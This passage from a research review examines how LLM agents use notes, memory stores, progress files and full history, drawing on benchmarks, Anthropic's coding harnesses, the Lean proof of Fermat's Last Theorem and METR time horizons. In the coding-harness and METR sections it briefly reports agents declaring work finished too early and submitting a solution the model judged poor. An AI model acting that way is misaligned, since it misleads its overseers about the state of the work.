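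Hu built a similar scaffold to test the claim. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, which it could rewrite at any time. After every 20 turns, the scaffold replaced the recent history with a summary written by the model. Playing a Chinese translation of FireRed, Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, though it is a single run.

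Some of the notes were useful. Early on, Fable 5 recorded that it could jump down ledges but not climb them, and it had no further trouble with ledges. Hu also looked at nine open-source scaffolds for Pokémon. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that scaffold had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

Notes could also ruin a run. In an earlier test, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed. It then relied on this note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu later added an instruction to treat notes as guesses.

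Much of Fable 5's information evidently came from its prior knowledge of Pokémon rather than from the screen or its notes, although Hu had told it not to rely on that knowledge. On turn 78, it wrote that it would have to collect a package called Oak's Parcel, which the game didn't mention until turn 219.

### The same notepad in an unfamiliar game

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu gave Fable 5 the same scaffold and 2,000 turns in a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that was probably almost absent from its training data.

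| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model updated its notes | 68 | 66 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 kept notes about as often in both games but made roughly a third as much progress in the unfamiliar one. Harder mazes in that game account for some of the gap, so the comparison can't show exactly how much remembered walkthroughs helped. It does suggest that taking notes during play is a poor substitute for already knowing the map.

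The model struggled mainly to keep track of places. On turn 456 it stood in front of a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and walked past. More than 1,100 turns later, a character sent it to that building, but it went back to its starting base instead. At turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the building was. It had added a map to its notes, using notation it invented, but the map didn't include the place it needed.

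A minimap like Gemini's might have helped here, even though Fable 5 could finish FireRed without one. Hu plans to try FireRed with a rearranged map, so that directions learned in training would mislead the model. Running both the original and rearranged versions without the notepad would show how much the notes contribute with and without prior knowledge of the route.

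## Memory systems compared with plain history across many sessions

Many agents' records are far shorter than the record of a Pokémon game and fit in the context window. In those cases, the simplest alternative to a memory system is to show the model the full history. Several experiments from 2026 compare memory systems with this approach and with plain retrieval.

### Chains of linked tasks

The earlier example of buying a camera body and then a lens comes from MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks by He and colleagues. Each task is a chain of about seven subtasks on average, and each subtask runs in its own session. One agent starts each session with the full history of earlier sessions in its prompt. The other agents receive only what a memory system or a search retrieves from that history.

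- In shopping, the agent buys six products in a row. At each step it has five options, some of which don't work with its earlier purchases.
- In group travel, people join a trip one by one and refer to each other's plans. One wants breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day, at a better-rated restaurant.
- In web search, each question adds a condition, and the final answer has to meet them all.
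- In formal reasoning, the agent works through the intermediate results of a mathematics or physics paper until it reaches the main one.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1-mini solved a whole task. It omits shopping and travel, where none of these agents succeeded more than 1% of the time. The last column is a recalculation that counts every task equally.

| | Search | Maths | Physics | Average of the five task sets | Share of all tasks |
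|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Letta | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% | 7% |
| Mem0 | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| Mirix | 10% | 18% | 35% | 13% | 5% |
| Mem0-g | 15% | 19% | 25% | 12% | 7% |
| ReasoningBank | 10% | 13% | 35% | 12% | 5% |
| Keyword retrieval | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% | 11% |
| Embedding retrieval | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Letta is the successor to MemGPT. Mem0 uses a model to extract short facts from the record, and Mem0-g also links them in a graph. Mirix keeps a structured store, and ReasoningBank stores written lessons. The two retrieval methods search the unedited record.

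Full history beats all five memory systems on the paper's average. But that average gives 20 physics problems the same weight as 270 trips, so one physics problem moves it by a percentage point. If every task counts equally, all five memory systems do at least as well as full history, and plain retrieval solves about twice as many tasks as full history does. Which method looks best depends heavily on how much web search the test contains.

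### When a store helps

Search histories average about 122,000 tokens, three times as long as those for shopping or travel. Agents given the full history solved 6% of the search tasks, compared with 24% for agents using Mem0 and 28% for those using keyword retrieval. He et al. suggest that a very long prompt overloads the model's attention and keeps the model's early mistakes in its context.

They also say that external memory helps with formal reasoning, but the success rates they report support this only for some of the retrieval methods. All five memory systems solved fewer maths and physics problems than the agent with full history.

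Partial-credit scores are more informative for shopping and travel. With full history, GPT-5.1-mini made 58% of its purchases correctly and met 52% of the travel constraints. With the memory systems, it made 27% to 50% of purchases correctly and met 0% to 36% of constraints, while the two plain retrieval methods came close to full history on both. These tasks depend on exact prices, ratings and product features, which a summary can easily drop.

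A rerun with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced much the same ranking. The averages were 19% with full history, 26% with embedding retrieval, 16% with Letta and 11% with Mem0-g. The stronger model used the full history far better in travel, where it met 89% of the constraints. With Letta, it met 15%.

MemoryArena's scaffold queried the memory only once, at the start of each subtask, which may have limited Letta's performance because MemGPT's design lets a model search again when its first search fails. The memory systems were also slower, taking 99 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for full history.

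### Losing information and failing to use it

He and colleagues identify two bottlenecks. A memory system may fail to keep or retrieve information a later step needs, or the agent may have the information and fail to use it.

Two of their travel examples show both problems. In the request about Rebecca's lunch, Letta retrieved about 3,000 characters, including the lunch's $48 price, and the agent picked a suitable restaurant at $45. The agent with full history had the same price within 20,000 characters and picked a restaurant at $19. For another trip, Letta didn't retrieve the original traveller's dates or departure city. The agent then looked for flights from New York in 2026, although the trip started from St. Petersburg in 2022.

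Agents often fail to use information even when the full history is in the prompt. In that setting, the agent met 48% of travel constraints that did not depend on earlier choices, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies.

In another test, the researchers added the correct results of all earlier subtasks to the full history, along with short descriptions of how to solve them. Success rose from 6% to 11% in search and from 26% to 42% in maths, in a run with a slightly higher starting score than the one in the table. Shopping and travel stayed at 5% or below. These gains overstate what better memory could do, because the correct results also fixed the agent's earlier mistakes.

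Surprisingly, an agent with every correct earlier answer solved only 11% of the search tasks, while one using keyword retrieval from an uncorrected record solved 28%. The first agent still had the whole history in its prompt, so much of retrieval's advantage in search probably came from leaving text out. Anthropic's findings from clearing old search results support this explanation.

Tests that only ask questions about the past miss cases where an agent remembers something but fails to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a deliberately minimal retrieval system matched published memory systems on three recall tests, but the systems differed clearly when the agent had to act on what it remembered. Stores of single facts worked best for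 applying stated rules, and summaries of longer passages worked best for following demonstrated patterns. The minimal system retrieved rules that the agent then failed to apply, and presenting those rules more clearly closed most of the gap.

### One conversation and three generations of model

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, varied the model as well as the memory. The test asked 152 questions about one conversation of 419 messages in 19 sessions, taken from LoCoMo, a widely used recall benchmark. The whole conversation fits in each model's context window.

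| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| Keyword retrieval | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| Pi, a coding agent | 63% | 91% | 99% |

Mem0 beats full history only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, and only by about six questions. It falls 12 points behind with GPT-6 Luna and ties with Claude Opus 5.5. Switching from GPT-4o-mini with full history to Opus with Mem0 adds 21 points. Averaged over the two possible orders of changing the memory and the model, Mem0 accounts for 2 of those points and the model for 19. Because the full-history baseline already contains every fact, the 2 points measure Mem0's benefit over the full record, not the benefit of having a record at all.

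With each model, extracting the facts for Mem0's store cost more than answering all 152 questions from the full history. With Opus, the extraction cost $25.88 and the full-history run cost $17.84. Each question is then cheaper with Mem0, so the extraction would pay for itself after roughly 370 to 600 questions about the same conversation, depending on the model.

Pi gets the conversation as a file and searches it with its own tools, without any prepared memory. With Opus, it answered 99% of the questions correctly for $6.95, and the only question it missed had a wrong answer key.

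Pi's 4-point lead over full history is misleading because its file included captions for shared photos and the full-history prompt did not. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on a photo, Pi scored 100% and full history 99%. Pi's results show that a strong model can match full history for less than half the cost.

Weaker models were much worse at searching on their own. With GPT-4o-mini, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code scored 28% and 29%. Claude Code almost never opened the file, so it mostly answered from the question alone.

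### The writer and the reader of a store

Peng then had each model answer from stores that the other models had written. Neither Mem0 nor Zep uses a language model for retrieval, so every reader saw the same retrieved text. This is a real crossed design, with the writer and the reader as its two factors. These are the results for the oldest and newest models:

| | Mem0, read by GPT-4o-mini | Mem0, read by Opus 5.5 | Zep, read by GPT-4o-mini | Zep, read by Opus 5.5 |
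|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 84% | 43% | 45% |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 89% | 95% | 66% | 87% |

For Mem0, the better writer adds 11 points and the better reader adds 6, regardless of which is changed first. The two effects do not interact, so they add up to the full 17-point gain.

With Zep, the gain from upgrading the writer or the reader depends more heavily on the other model. The better reader adds only 2 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory store, but 21 when Opus wrote it. Switching the writer from GPT-4o-mini to Opus adds 23 points with the weaker reader and 42 with the stronger one. Averaged over both orders of upgrading, the writer accounts for 32.5 of the 44 points gained and the reader for 11.5, but neither average predicts the gain from a single upgrade.

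This is likely because even a strong reader can't use a fact that the writer left out, so its ability makes little difference until the store is good. Mem0 also passed up to 200 facts to the reader, while Zep passed only 20 connections from its graph, which may have made it harder for the reader to compensate for a gap in Zep's store.

A more capable model doesn't always write a better memory store. Every reader model scored 3 or 4 points lower with the Mem0 store written by GPT-6 Luna than with the one written by GPT-4o-mini, although Luna scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o-mini when both read the full history.

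In *ContextFact*, by contrast, changing the reader mattered far more than changing the writer, so their relative importance may depend on the models, systems and questions tested. Peng's study is also small, with one conversation and one run for each combination, and its GPT-4o-mini judge is lenient. Each question is worth two thirds of a percentage point, so the evidence for Zep's large interaction is much stronger than the evidence for Luna's disadvantage as a writer. All the questions test recall, so the study doesn't show whether the same pattern would appear in long tasks.

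### Verdicts that one component can reverse

Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, showed that a comparison can easily credit the wrong part. The test used LongMemEval, the benchmark used in the Zep study, which pairs each question with about 50 sessions of conversation.

On 88 questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, Mem0, which extracts facts, scored 72.7% and plain retrieval scored 61.4%. Mem0 used an OpenAI embedding model, while plain retrieval used MiniLM, a small free one. When Wang gave plain retrieval a similar OpenAI model and changed nothing else, it scored 73.9%, one question more than Mem0. The original 11-point gap therefore doesn't show that extracting facts helped.

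Mem0 also needed more than 1,000 model calls and about two hours to process each conversation history, and it cost about 50 times as much as plain retrieval. But the comparison covers only two of the benchmark's six question types. It leaves out questions about dates and changed facts, where extraction might help most.

Changing the base model had an even larger effect.

| | Questions | Plain retrieval | Full history |
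|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |

Depending on the model, full history scores 14 points higher than retrieval, 31 points lower, or about the same. Claude Sonnet did badly mainly because it replied to 188 of the 300 questions that the conversation didn't contain the answer, although the answer was in its prompt. Cutting the history to less than half its length raised the model's score to 38%. The rows cover different numbers of questions, so scores can be fairly compared only within a row.

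*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) found a similar reversal. Plain retrieval beat full history by more than 6 points on one benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, but lost to it by 20 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers who tested only one of these models could therefore recommend the wrong method for the other.

*MemDelta* also includes the no-memory and irrelevant-text baselines that many comparisons lack. GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% of the questions without any record and 3.2% with random passages from the record. Plain retrieval added 45 points over no memory.

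But one question asks for the name of a playlist the user created on Spotify, which no model could work out by reasoning alone. The 2.2% shows only that the questions depend on such facts. It is not evidence for any particular memory design, because even a simple search provides most of the gain.

Notes written by the model did worse than plain retrieval. GPT-4o-mini kept a scratchpad of up to 4,096 tokens, rewrote it after each session, and scored 42% on the first 100 questions. Wang compares this with plain retrieval's 47.2% on all 500 questions, which understates the gap. On the 70 questions about something the user said in a single session, the scratchpad scored 58.6% and plain retrieval 75.7%. With the scratchpad, the model correctly answered only one of the 30 questions that combine several sessions.

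### Plain retrieval against eleven systems

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with almost the same name as Peng's, tested eleven memory systems with three models on three benchmarks. It uses "memory tax" for the questions that plain retrieval gets right and a memory system gets wrong, and "memory benefit" for the reverse.

The systems scored below plain retrieval in 90 of the 99 comparisons. That baseline searched the record twice, which may have given it a slight advantage. Against a single search, the systems still scored lower in 75 comparisons. They all used the same embedding model, so the problem Wang found can't explain the result.

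The memory systems did answer some questions that plain retrieval got wrong. In one conversation, a user mentions fixing a fence "three weeks ago" and trimming the goats' hooves "about two weeks ago". A system called SimpleMem converted the first phrase into a date when it stored the fact, and the model worked out that the fence came first. Plain retrieval found both remarks, but the model got the order wrong.

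The losses had two causes. Some systems dropped details while writing the store. Others kept the details but split, padded or reworded them, which made them harder to find. Even when an extracted store is a poor replacement for the original record, it can be useful alongside it. Searching both fixed part of the problem. With a mid-sized Qwen model, it raised SimpleMem's accuracy on LongMemEval from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above plain retrieval's 81.4%.

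He, Zhoubian and colleagues also tested agents on new tasks after a practice phase, using a small model with 4 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, success rose from 52.2% without memory to 73.1% when the agent saw two similar past attempts in full. ReasoningBank's written lessons did worse than these full attempts in five of six environments, the opposite of its original result on websites. This may be because small models write poor lessons, since the original test used much larger models. In the online shop, every form of memory made the agent perform worse.

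### An agent that searches text files

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven memory systems and full history with a much plainer agent. This agent keeps the record as text files, which it searches with grep, a standard text-matching tool, and reads with a second tool. It doesn't organise anything in advance, and decides what to look for once it sees the question.

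This agent had the best average rank across the tests, 3.67, followed by full history at 4.00 and the seven memory systems at 4.17 to 7.33. But on LoCoMo it scored 45.0%, the lowest of all, compared with 61.5% for full history. On a collection of Wikipedia passages too large for the context window, it scored 87.5%, compared with 58.0% for full history.

Memory systems did badly on many questions about what an agent had done, such as how often it scrolled before leaving a product page. For 60 of these questions, the team checked whether each system's store still contained the answer. HippoRAG, which turns a record into a graph of people, things and facts, had kept it for only 10%, because it discards step numbers and actions. PlugMem had kept it for 98%, yet scored between 17% and 25% on these tests because its search seldom found the right detail, so a larger or more faithful store would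 not help it much.

Preparing an index worked better when an answer had to combine several parts of the record. On LoCoMo, where 61% of questions required this, the indexed systems beat the text-file agent by 13 to 14 points on average. The researchers then built AutoMEM, which can search both the raw files and an index. It had an average rank of 3.10 and scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, but it needed several model calls per question.

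On tasks that required action, most methods scored about the same. In ALFWorld, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 46.7% of the time without a memory system and 43.3% with the best one. The researchers then wrote rules based on expert play and put them in the prompt, which raised success to 71.7%. Training the model further raised it to 86.7%.

Text outside the model could improve this agent by 25 points, but its memory systems didn't produce the right text. According to Chen and colleagues, the systems recorded what had happened in particular attempts instead of general procedures. Even with the sheet, the agent still failed 17 of the 32 tasks it had originally failed. In those tasks, the right move depended on details such as which cupboards were already open, and the agent sometimes followed a rule that didn't fit. The gain of 21 points in *Memory Tax* shows that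 ALFWorld agents can learn more from past attempts than this one did, but the agent in that paper saw complete examples of similar tasks.

### The claim that memory matters more than the model

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* takes a much more favourable view of memory. It argues that having memory often makes a bigger difference than the choice of base model, and that investing in memory can bring gains as large as those from a better model, or larger. None of the three examples it gives as support matches the original research.

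The Generative Agents example, as noted earlier, rests on a simulation that never took place and a study with a single base model.

One survey states that removing Voyager's skill library made its progress 15.3 times slower. That figure comes from the comparison with AutoGPT, and the survey correctly describes it elsewhere as a comparison with earlier agents. Removing the library barely delayed Voyager's first tools.

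The survey reports that on MemoryArena, replacing an active memory system with full history cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%. The published MemoryArena paper does not contain this result. Its highest average is 26%, for Sonnet with embedding retrieval, and full history averages slightly higher than the memory systems. The survey came out before the conference version of the paper, so it may have used other figures.

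MemoryArena doesn't support the general claim either. It tests no agent without memory, and the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of memory method. With full history, four models averaged between 9% and 19%. With GPT-5.1-mini, the different ways of supplying history averaged between 12% and 20%.

The recall tests provide better evidence for the survey's claim. In *Memory Tax*, plain retrieval raised accuracy on LongMemEval by 63 points for the smallest model and 72 for the strongest. With retrieval in place, replacing the smallest model with the strongest added 18 points. Access to the record mattered more than the model there, for the same reason that GPT-4o-mini scored 2.2% without it. Once an agent can read or search the record, a dedicated memory system adds much less, and in Peng's test a better model added far more than such a system did.

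## Coding agents that work from files and progress notes

A coding agent has an advantage over the agents in the recall tests because the software it is building stays on disk when the scaffold clears the agent's context window.

But code doesn't show which features are still missing, which approaches failed, or whether a half-written function is a mistake or just unfinished. Developers therefore rely on a few other records, some of them long familiar from ordinary software work:

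- Version history, usually kept with a program called Git, stores each saved change (a commit) with a message and lets the agent return to an earlier version.
- Automated tests check whether parts of the program behave as intended.
- A feature list sets out what the finished program has to do.
- A progress file is a log of what each session did.

### Building a chat site over many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) explains how the company used these records to have Claude build web applications. The main example is a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

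Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, was not enough for even Claude Opus 4.5 to build a production-quality site from only a brief request. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend a lot of time getting the basic application to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the site worked and declare the job done.

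Anthropic's solution was to use the first session to prepare the project. In that session the model creates a progress file, a script that starts the site, a first Git commit and a list of more than 200 features. The entry for the "new chat" button, for example, has five steps for testing the button, such as clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar, and a `passes` field that starts as false.

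Each later session follows the same routine:

1. The model reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important unfinished feature.
3. It starts the site and tests the basics, for example by sending a chat message, so that it can fix existing bugs before adding code.
4. It builds the one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the model changes `passes` to true. It commits the code and adds a summary to the progress file.

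The prompt forbids the model from changing anything else in the feature list. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document.

Anthropic matches each part of the routine to a failure it had seen:

| Failure | What the first session prepares | What later sessions do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the whole project finished too early | The feature list | Read the list and choose one feature |
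| Leaving bugs or undocumented work behind | The Git repository and progress file | Read both, test the basics, and update both at the end |
| Marking a feature as done too early | The feature list | Test the feature carefully before changing `passes` |
| Spending time working out how to run the site | The start-up script | Read the script |

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries and never opened them. Here the prompt tells the model to read its notes at the start of every session, which makes that failure much less likely.

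The prompts contribute a lot to the agents' performance. Anthropic calls the first session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but they differ only in their opening prompt. The instruction to work on one feature at a time might help even a model that could see its whole history. Anthropic also says browser testing dramatically improved performance, but such testing has little to do with memory. Anthropic reports no scores and doesn't compare its setup with an agent that had the same instructions but no progress file.

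### What Anthropic dropped as models improved

The routine clears the context window between sessions. This helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit of its window, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this behavior, but starting again with an empty window and a handoff file did.

The habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, according to a later post by Anthropic, so the company stopped clearing the context window and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), dates the change one model later, to Opus 4.6.

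The scaffold also gained a planner that turned a short request into a full specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that tried out the application and sent back criticism. The table is based on Anthropic's written account.

| | November 2025 | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Cleared between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
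| Work | One feature per session | One feature at a time, in "sprints" | One continuous build |
| Testing | By the coding agent | By the evaluator after each sprint | By the evaluator after the build |
| Shared state | Files | Files | Files |

Anthropic compared the Opus 4.5 version of the scaffold with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold's program produced a playable game. That run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's run. This is one example, and the two versions differed in planning, testing and spending as well as in their use of files.

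The engineer who built the scaffold first tried to simplify it by cutting many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative. Without the planner, the generator built an application with fewer features. Opus 4.6 still worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator became unnecessary on easier tasks but still found gaps in harder ones. In a music-production program, for example, it found that the record button turned on and off without recording any sound.

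These resembled ablations, but Anthropic reports no scores for them, and none of them removed the files. Compaction is also closer to external memory than it looks, because the scaffold stores the summary as text and feeds it back to the model.

Prabaker and Wilson warn that such summaries lose information and can drift from the facts. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, which deals with this by keeping a complete log of events outside the context window. The model can reread any part of the log, much as MemGPT could search its old messages. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

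A detailed file can also do harm. Prabaker and Wilson say that the original feature list, with its hundreds of entries, could commit later sessions to design mistakes made in the first session. The newer planner therefore leaves out most technical detail.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 steps

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, and the agents' plan closely followed his proof. They wrote out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

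The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as in Lean's main mathematical library.

The finished proof is too long for any context window. Even at ten tokens a line, it would fill a million-token window 130 times. By Anthropic's count, the agents wrote about six billion tokens in all.

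Prove2Me stores the project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove A from them while others work on B and C. The platform tracks these dependencies. It also stores a description of each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can search for existing results and reuse them. Anthropic says this led to a simpler proof.

An agent therefore needs only the exact statement of B and the fact that Lean has accepted a colleague's proof of it, not the details of the proof. A store of checked theorems is much better than the notes that GPT-5.4 damaged by rewriting them, because a false theorem can't pass the check. A misleading description can still slow down a search, but it can't make the proof wrong.

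Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof contains no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

LEGO-Prover, the earlier system that hardly ever reused its stored lemmas, worked on separate problems. Every agent in the Fermat project worked towards the same theorem, so a proved result was much more likely to be useful.

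The store also changed the kind of task each agent faced. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is an enormous task, but many of the 29,500 theorems were presumably modest, and agents could prove them in parallel. Dividing the work this way required a good plan, and Wiles's proof supplied much of it.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the Zig programming language to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

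The old code was a detailed record of what the new program had to do. Sumner also set up shared files before the main run. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) lists a porting guide, a table of "lifetimes" and a trial on three files.

A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a reference to data stays valid. Rust's compiler checks lifetimes, while Zig leaves them to the programmer. Agents working out lifetimes separately could have made incompatible choices in files that had to fit together. A shared table presumably prevented many such conflicts.

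*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's version history by kiriz, reports that the checks changed as the project grew. In the first three days the agents made about 3,000 commits, or more than 40 an hour. A background process kept compiling the code and wrote any errors to a log. The parallel agents read the log and fixed the errors as they worked through the 96 parts of the program. Later they used separate branches of the code, which an automated system checked.

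No model wrote the error log, so it couldn't contain a model's mistaken belief that a file was finished. But code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the Rust compiler is a weaker check than Lean was for the Fermat proof.

Both projects relied heavily on shared files, and the parallel agents probably needed some common record. The results show what a strong model can do with a good memory store and frequent checks. But neither team repeated its project without the theorem descriptions, the porting guide or the lifetime table, so we can't tell how much any of these files contributed.

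### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress on long software tasks comes from the research group METR, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects an agent using that model to succeed half the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls:

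chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is 12 hours and b is 1 (an invented value), it has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person three hours.

The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

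Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

METR (2026) estimates from its current set of 228 tasks that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, nearly a sevenfold increase each year. Its estimate from the previous, smaller set was 165 days.

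The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that show where it fails. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

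Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's successors made their early gains in the easier range, so measuring progress in hours probably understates the more recent improvements.

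### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds advice before each action, has the model propose several actions, and carries out the one rated highest in other model calls. METR has not tuned either scaffold to one company's models.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have much longer instructions, including one to keep to-do lists on long tasks. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan. Each company has tuned its agent to its own models, so one might expect the models to have much longer horizons with these agents.

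METR (2026) tested this with one model from each company. To account for chance, it repeatedly resampled the results at random and recalculated the horizons.

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Samples in which the company's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code and ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex and Triframe | 14.5% |

The result for Opus 4.5 is almost exactly what two equally good scaffolds would produce. For GPT-5, METR's scaffold looks somewhat better, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

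This is good evidence that the extra features of these two products added little on METR's tasks. But scaffolds can matter. As described earlier, a different scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points. METR's preliminary runs also suggest that which scaffold works better depends on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe.

The companies' products may also have been at a disadvantage. People usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex.

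In one run, a written plan seems to have made the result worse. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects ticking items off made the model less likely to reopen them.

### Growing horizons and the file system

Wilson describes how the time horizon rose from about one hour with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6. Because both models used a minimal scaffold, the rise is strong evidence that better models account for most of the growth. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because METR chooses a scaffold for each model after a trial on a small set of tasks, and sometimes adjusts it.

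Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, argues instead in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses. METR's comparison is evidence against harnesses as the main explanation, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It doesn't show how much tools contribute, because the agents had tools in every scaffold. But older models had tools too, so access alone doesn't explain why newer models do so much better. Newer models may have learned to use tools better, and that improvement would be in the weights.

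Every agent in METR's comparison could read and change files. A ReAct agent has no special memory system, but it can save its code, run it later and leave itself notes. Because the comparison included no agent without a file system, it shows only that elaborate scaffolds add little to an agent that already has one.

METR's longer tasks probably depend on such records. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where new problems "only make sense if you know what you already tried". An agent can get that knowledge from its transcript, its notes or the state of the code. A better model makes fewer errors at each step, so by the step-accuracy formula it can finish longer tasks. It may also write clearer code and more useful notes, so its longer horizon could reflect both effects.

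METR's tasks also leave out much of the work that progress files are for. Each task is self-contained, and both people and agents start with no history of the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Picking up a project after months of decisions depends much more on what someone wrote down.

### Testing the progress file on its own

The closest quantitative test is the ten-model study by Khanal and colleagues, in which adding notes slightly lowered the average score. But its runs did not continue from an earlier session, so a progress file was of little use.

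A direct test would stop a coding agent partway through a project and give copies of its repository to several new sessions with empty context windows. One session would get everything, one would lack the progress file, one would lack both the progress file and the Git history, and one would lack only the feature list. Since each copy contains the same code, differences in the finished software would come from the missing records. The test should also count the tokens each session uses before it makes useful progress, because Anthropic's early agents could often recover from missing notes but wasted a lot of time doing so.

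The feature list might well matter more than the progress file. A capable model can work out much of what happened from the code and its history, but neither lists everything the user still wants.

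## What this means for limiting, inspecting and testing agents

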